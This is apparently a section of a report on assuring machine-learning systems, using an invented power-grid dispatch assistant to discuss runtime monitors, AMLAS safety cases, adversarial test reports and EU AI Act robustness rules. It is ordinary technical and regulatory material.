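Developers need a way to enforce an operating limit. One way is a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during use whether the conditions for safe operation still hold. The AMLAS guidance describes a car with a pedestrian detector that developers have approved only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

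The grid company's monitor withholds the assistant's advice when it detects the line trip and the wind drop together, and the dispatcher then works alone. Let m be the share of dangerous evenings that the monitor misses and f the share of other evenings on which it raises a false alarm. If false alarms occur at random, the failure probability in the independent case is approximately

P = 0.001 × [m + 0.1(1 − m)] + 0.00018(1 − f) + 0.002f

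The first term covers the dangerous evenings, the second covers the assistant's remaining failures, and the third covers failures by dispatchers who lost good advice because of a false alarm.

| Missed cases | False alarms | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real | Failures per 100,000 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 0 | – | 118 |
| 50% | 1% | 4 | 1 in 21 | 75 |
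| 10% | 1% | 4 | 1 in 12 | 39 |
| 10% | 20% | 73 | 1 in 223 | 73 |
| 1% | 50% | 182 | 1 in 506 | 120 |

The last monitor catches almost every dangerous evening but is slightly worse than having no monitor. Each dangerous evening caught prevents 0.9 failures on average, and each false alarm adds about 0.0018 failures. One catch therefore offsets roughly 495 false alarms, and the last monitor raises more than that per catch.

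This calculation assumes that dispatchers respond to every alarm. If they ignored half the alarms from the monitor in the third row because 11 in 12 are false, failures would double to 78 per 100,000 evenings.

The company can measure the two error rates separately. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of dangerous cases, it needs about 30 simulated cases without a miss, drawn in proportion to how often each variant occurs. These shouldn't include cases its engineers used to build the monitor. For false alarms, the company can run the monitor on recorded data from the real grid, because the monitor doesn't change what happens next. 300 ordinary evenings without an alarm would put the false-alarm rate below 1%.

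If the assistant and the monitor use the same sensors, a false wind reading could mislead both. The retest should therefore attack them together and reward the adversary only for failures that occur without an alarm.

### Where test results fit in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS provides a template for the part about a machine-learning component. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. The process produces 34 pieces of documentary evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, AMLAS sits below SACE, which provides guidance for the system as a whole. In a safety case for a grid assistant, the dispatcher's role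 belongs in the system-level argument.

Adversarial tests contribute something to most of the claims in such an argument but can't establish any of them alone.

| Claim | What adversarial tests contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements are the right ones | Harmful behaviour that no requirement covers | Hazard analysis with the people who run the system |
| The assistant meets them | Counterexamples | Random or weighted tests, or a formal proof |
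| The simulator is close enough to reality | Cases to repeat elsewhere | Comparisons with real operation |
| The monitor catches errors in use | Cases to measure how many it misses | Recorded operation to measure false alarms |
| The response to an alarm is safe | Scenarios for exercises | Timed exercises with dispatchers |
| The assistant remains safe in service | Conditions to watch for | Service records |

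The third claim is often the hardest to support. The AMLAS guidance requires evidence that the test platform represents the real one but doesn't develop that part of the argument. It suggests a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in the real environment while a stable one remains in control. However, a shadow deployment, like recorded data, can't show the consequences of the assistant's recommendations.

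AMLAS also requires developers to predict the component's errors from test results and record them in an *erroneous behaviour log*, so that engineers can design the rest of the system to cope with them. Adversarial findings naturally belong in this log. For reinforcement learning, Imrie and colleagues want the log to cover whole sequences of states. In the grid example, an entry that recorded only the final overload would omit the substation split that caused it.

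The verification team keeps its test cases secret from the developers. Otherwise, as the AMLAS guidance explains, developers could produce a model that passes those cases without fixing the general problem. For the same reason, the team needs new cases after a repair.

In supervised learning, the hidden test material is a data set. A reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues replace the data sets with three plans for training, internal testing and verification. They demonstrate the process with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out.

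| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collided with the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests and the random verification tests but missed two of its three targets when it started near an obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the planning stage.

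The example also shows that a pass mark can easily give a false impression of precision. With 500 trials, a result of 60.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 56.5% to 65.1%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would have about a one-in-five chance of passing. For the same reason, the 57.6% result isn't clear evidence that the vehicle does worse near obstacles. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the comparison uses an average, so many missions may have exceeded the limit even in the tests that the vehicle passed. The requirements also don't specify whether the vehicle must meet them from every type of starting position or only on average, and the verdict on the difficult starts depends on that.

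### What a test report should contain

An operator who receives only a list of failures can't carry out the steps described so far. The AMLAS guidance asks verifiers to record which tests they ran, why they chose them, and the bounds and settings they used. For an adversarial test, the report on the invented assistant might contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Assistant version 3.2, without data checks; dispatcher follows all advice |
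| Simulator | Version 1.8; repairs always take ten minutes; no substation interlocks |
| Adversary | Search over line trips, wind drops and generator failures; sees only the assistant's outputs |
| Budget | Three searches of 100,000 episodes from different starting points |
| Disturbance model | Outage records for 2016–2025; events treated as independent |
| Failures found | 41 episodes in two groups, with seeds and the first harmful recommendation |
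| Random test | 121 failures in 100,000 episodes |
| Searches that found none | False readings of up to 10% on one meter; 50,000 episodes |

The random test gives a failure rate of 0.00121, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.0010 to 0.0014. The engineers can't estimate this rate from the 41 failures found by the search. According to the entry on the disturbance model, the rate holds only if the events are independent. Based on the simulator entry, the engineers should also check whether an interlock would have prevented the substation split.

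Unsuccessful searches are easy to leave out but important for setting operating limits. The last entry provides some support for using the assistant when one meter is slightly wrong, but none for larger errors or several faulty meters. A later team with a bigger budget could continue with those conditions. The report should also list searches that crashed or that the testers stopped early. Otherwise an operator might assume the testers had covered those conditions.

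If the assistant could come under deliberate attack, the full report should stay confidential, since seeds and failing sequences would also help an attacker.

### What laws and standards require

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the most general legal requirement, which comes from the EU's AI Act. High-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup systems or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article doesn't mention adversarial testing in simulation or give a numerical pass mark. It leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks and requires the Commission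 to encourage their development.

Article 15 was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

It is unclear whether a grid assistant would count as high-risk. Tjhay and colleagues describe congestion management as a high-risk task, but the Act treats AI in the electricity supply as high-risk only if it is a *safety component*. Under the July 2026 amendment, a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amending regulation's introduction, a system intended only for user assistance or performance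 optimisation has no safety function.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines, but they don't settle whether an assistant that advises grid dispatchers is high-risk. In these examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then merely enriches the decision-making process. A tool that warns of outages isn't high-risk either, partly because a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. An assistant that recommends a harmful substation split can cause one if the dispatcher follows its advice, which is a good argument for treating it as high-risk.

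An assistant could also be exempt in two other cases. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, the rule applies only if the operator is designated as a critical entity. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining counted as a significant change, this exemption could discourage a company from retraining a system to fix a known weakness.

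For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the Act requires the supplier to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The invented assistant's 99.88% success rate would look excellent in those instructions. Article 13 is more useful to an operator because it also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that can reduce performance, such as a line trip during a wind drop.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides vocabulary for such tests. Tjhay and colleagues explain that it defines properties such as *stability*, whether the output stays the same when the input varies, and *reachability*, whether the system can enter a given state, such as a blackout. They add that the standard mainly suits tasks such as classification and doesn't provide performance measures for these properties, so they had to devise their own.

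Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft systems, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes aviation law. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions of use and justify their performance targets, but sets no general pass mark. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning; EASA left reinforcement learning for later.

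UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in vehicles, requires manufacturers that submit simulation results to show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurate and correct it is, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The regulation does not set a single accuracy threshold for all simulators.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does contain numerical pass marks for the vehicle itself. When another car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

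v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The formula allows for a short reaction time followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it excludes many collisions that no system could have avoided. A comparable rule for a power grid would be much harder to write, because the available remedies depend on the state of the whole network.

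### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A fixed threshold is valuable because nobody can move it after seeing the results. A company that has already paid for an assistant has a motive to dismiss a failure as unrealistic. A fixed threshold also lets a regulator treat suppliers equally. The wording of Article 15 offers less protection than a fixed threshold. *Article 15*, a guide to the article by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, classifies the adequacy of accuracy thresholds and robustness tests as a matter for contextual assessment instead of a yes-or-no check.

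Testers can meet a threshold by changing their assumptions. A limit of 100 failures per 100,000 evenings would reject the unrepaired assistant, which has 118. If the testers assumed that the line trips on 0.8% of evenings instead of 1%, the figure would fall to 94 and the same assistant would pass. A failure-rate threshold is also unsuitable for deliberate attacks, because their probability can't be estimated reliably. A regulator could instead specify how much computing testers must use to search for an attack, but failing to find one would still be weak evidence that none exists.

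A sensible compromise is to let the people who know the system choose the threshold, but make them commit to it and its assumptions before testing starts. The threshold should apply to the dispatcher and assistant together, with current practice as the baseline. For example, the grid company might require that dispatchers using the assistant fail at most half as often as dispatchers working alone, both when line trips and wind drops are independent and when the line is five times as likely to trip during a wind drop.

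| Failures per 100,000 evenings | Independent | Five times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate allowed | 105 | 124 |
| Unrepaired assistant | 118 | 518 |
| Assistant with a monitor (10% missed, 1% false alarms) | 39 | 115 |

The unrepaired assistant fails under both assumptions, and the assistant with the monitor passes under both, though only narrowly under the second. If the retest finds no new kind of failure, the company can approve the assistant for evening peaks on the current grid layout, with the monitor running and a dispatcher who has practised the fallback procedure.

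The approval should also specify when to reconsider it. The assistant with the monitor would no longer meet the requirement if the line tripped during a wind drop on more than about two evenings a year. If the true rate is one evening in 1,000, there is a 5% chance of two or more such evenings in a year. Two within a year would therefore be a good reason to suspend the approval and re-estimate the risk, even if the dispatcher had handled both without a power cut.
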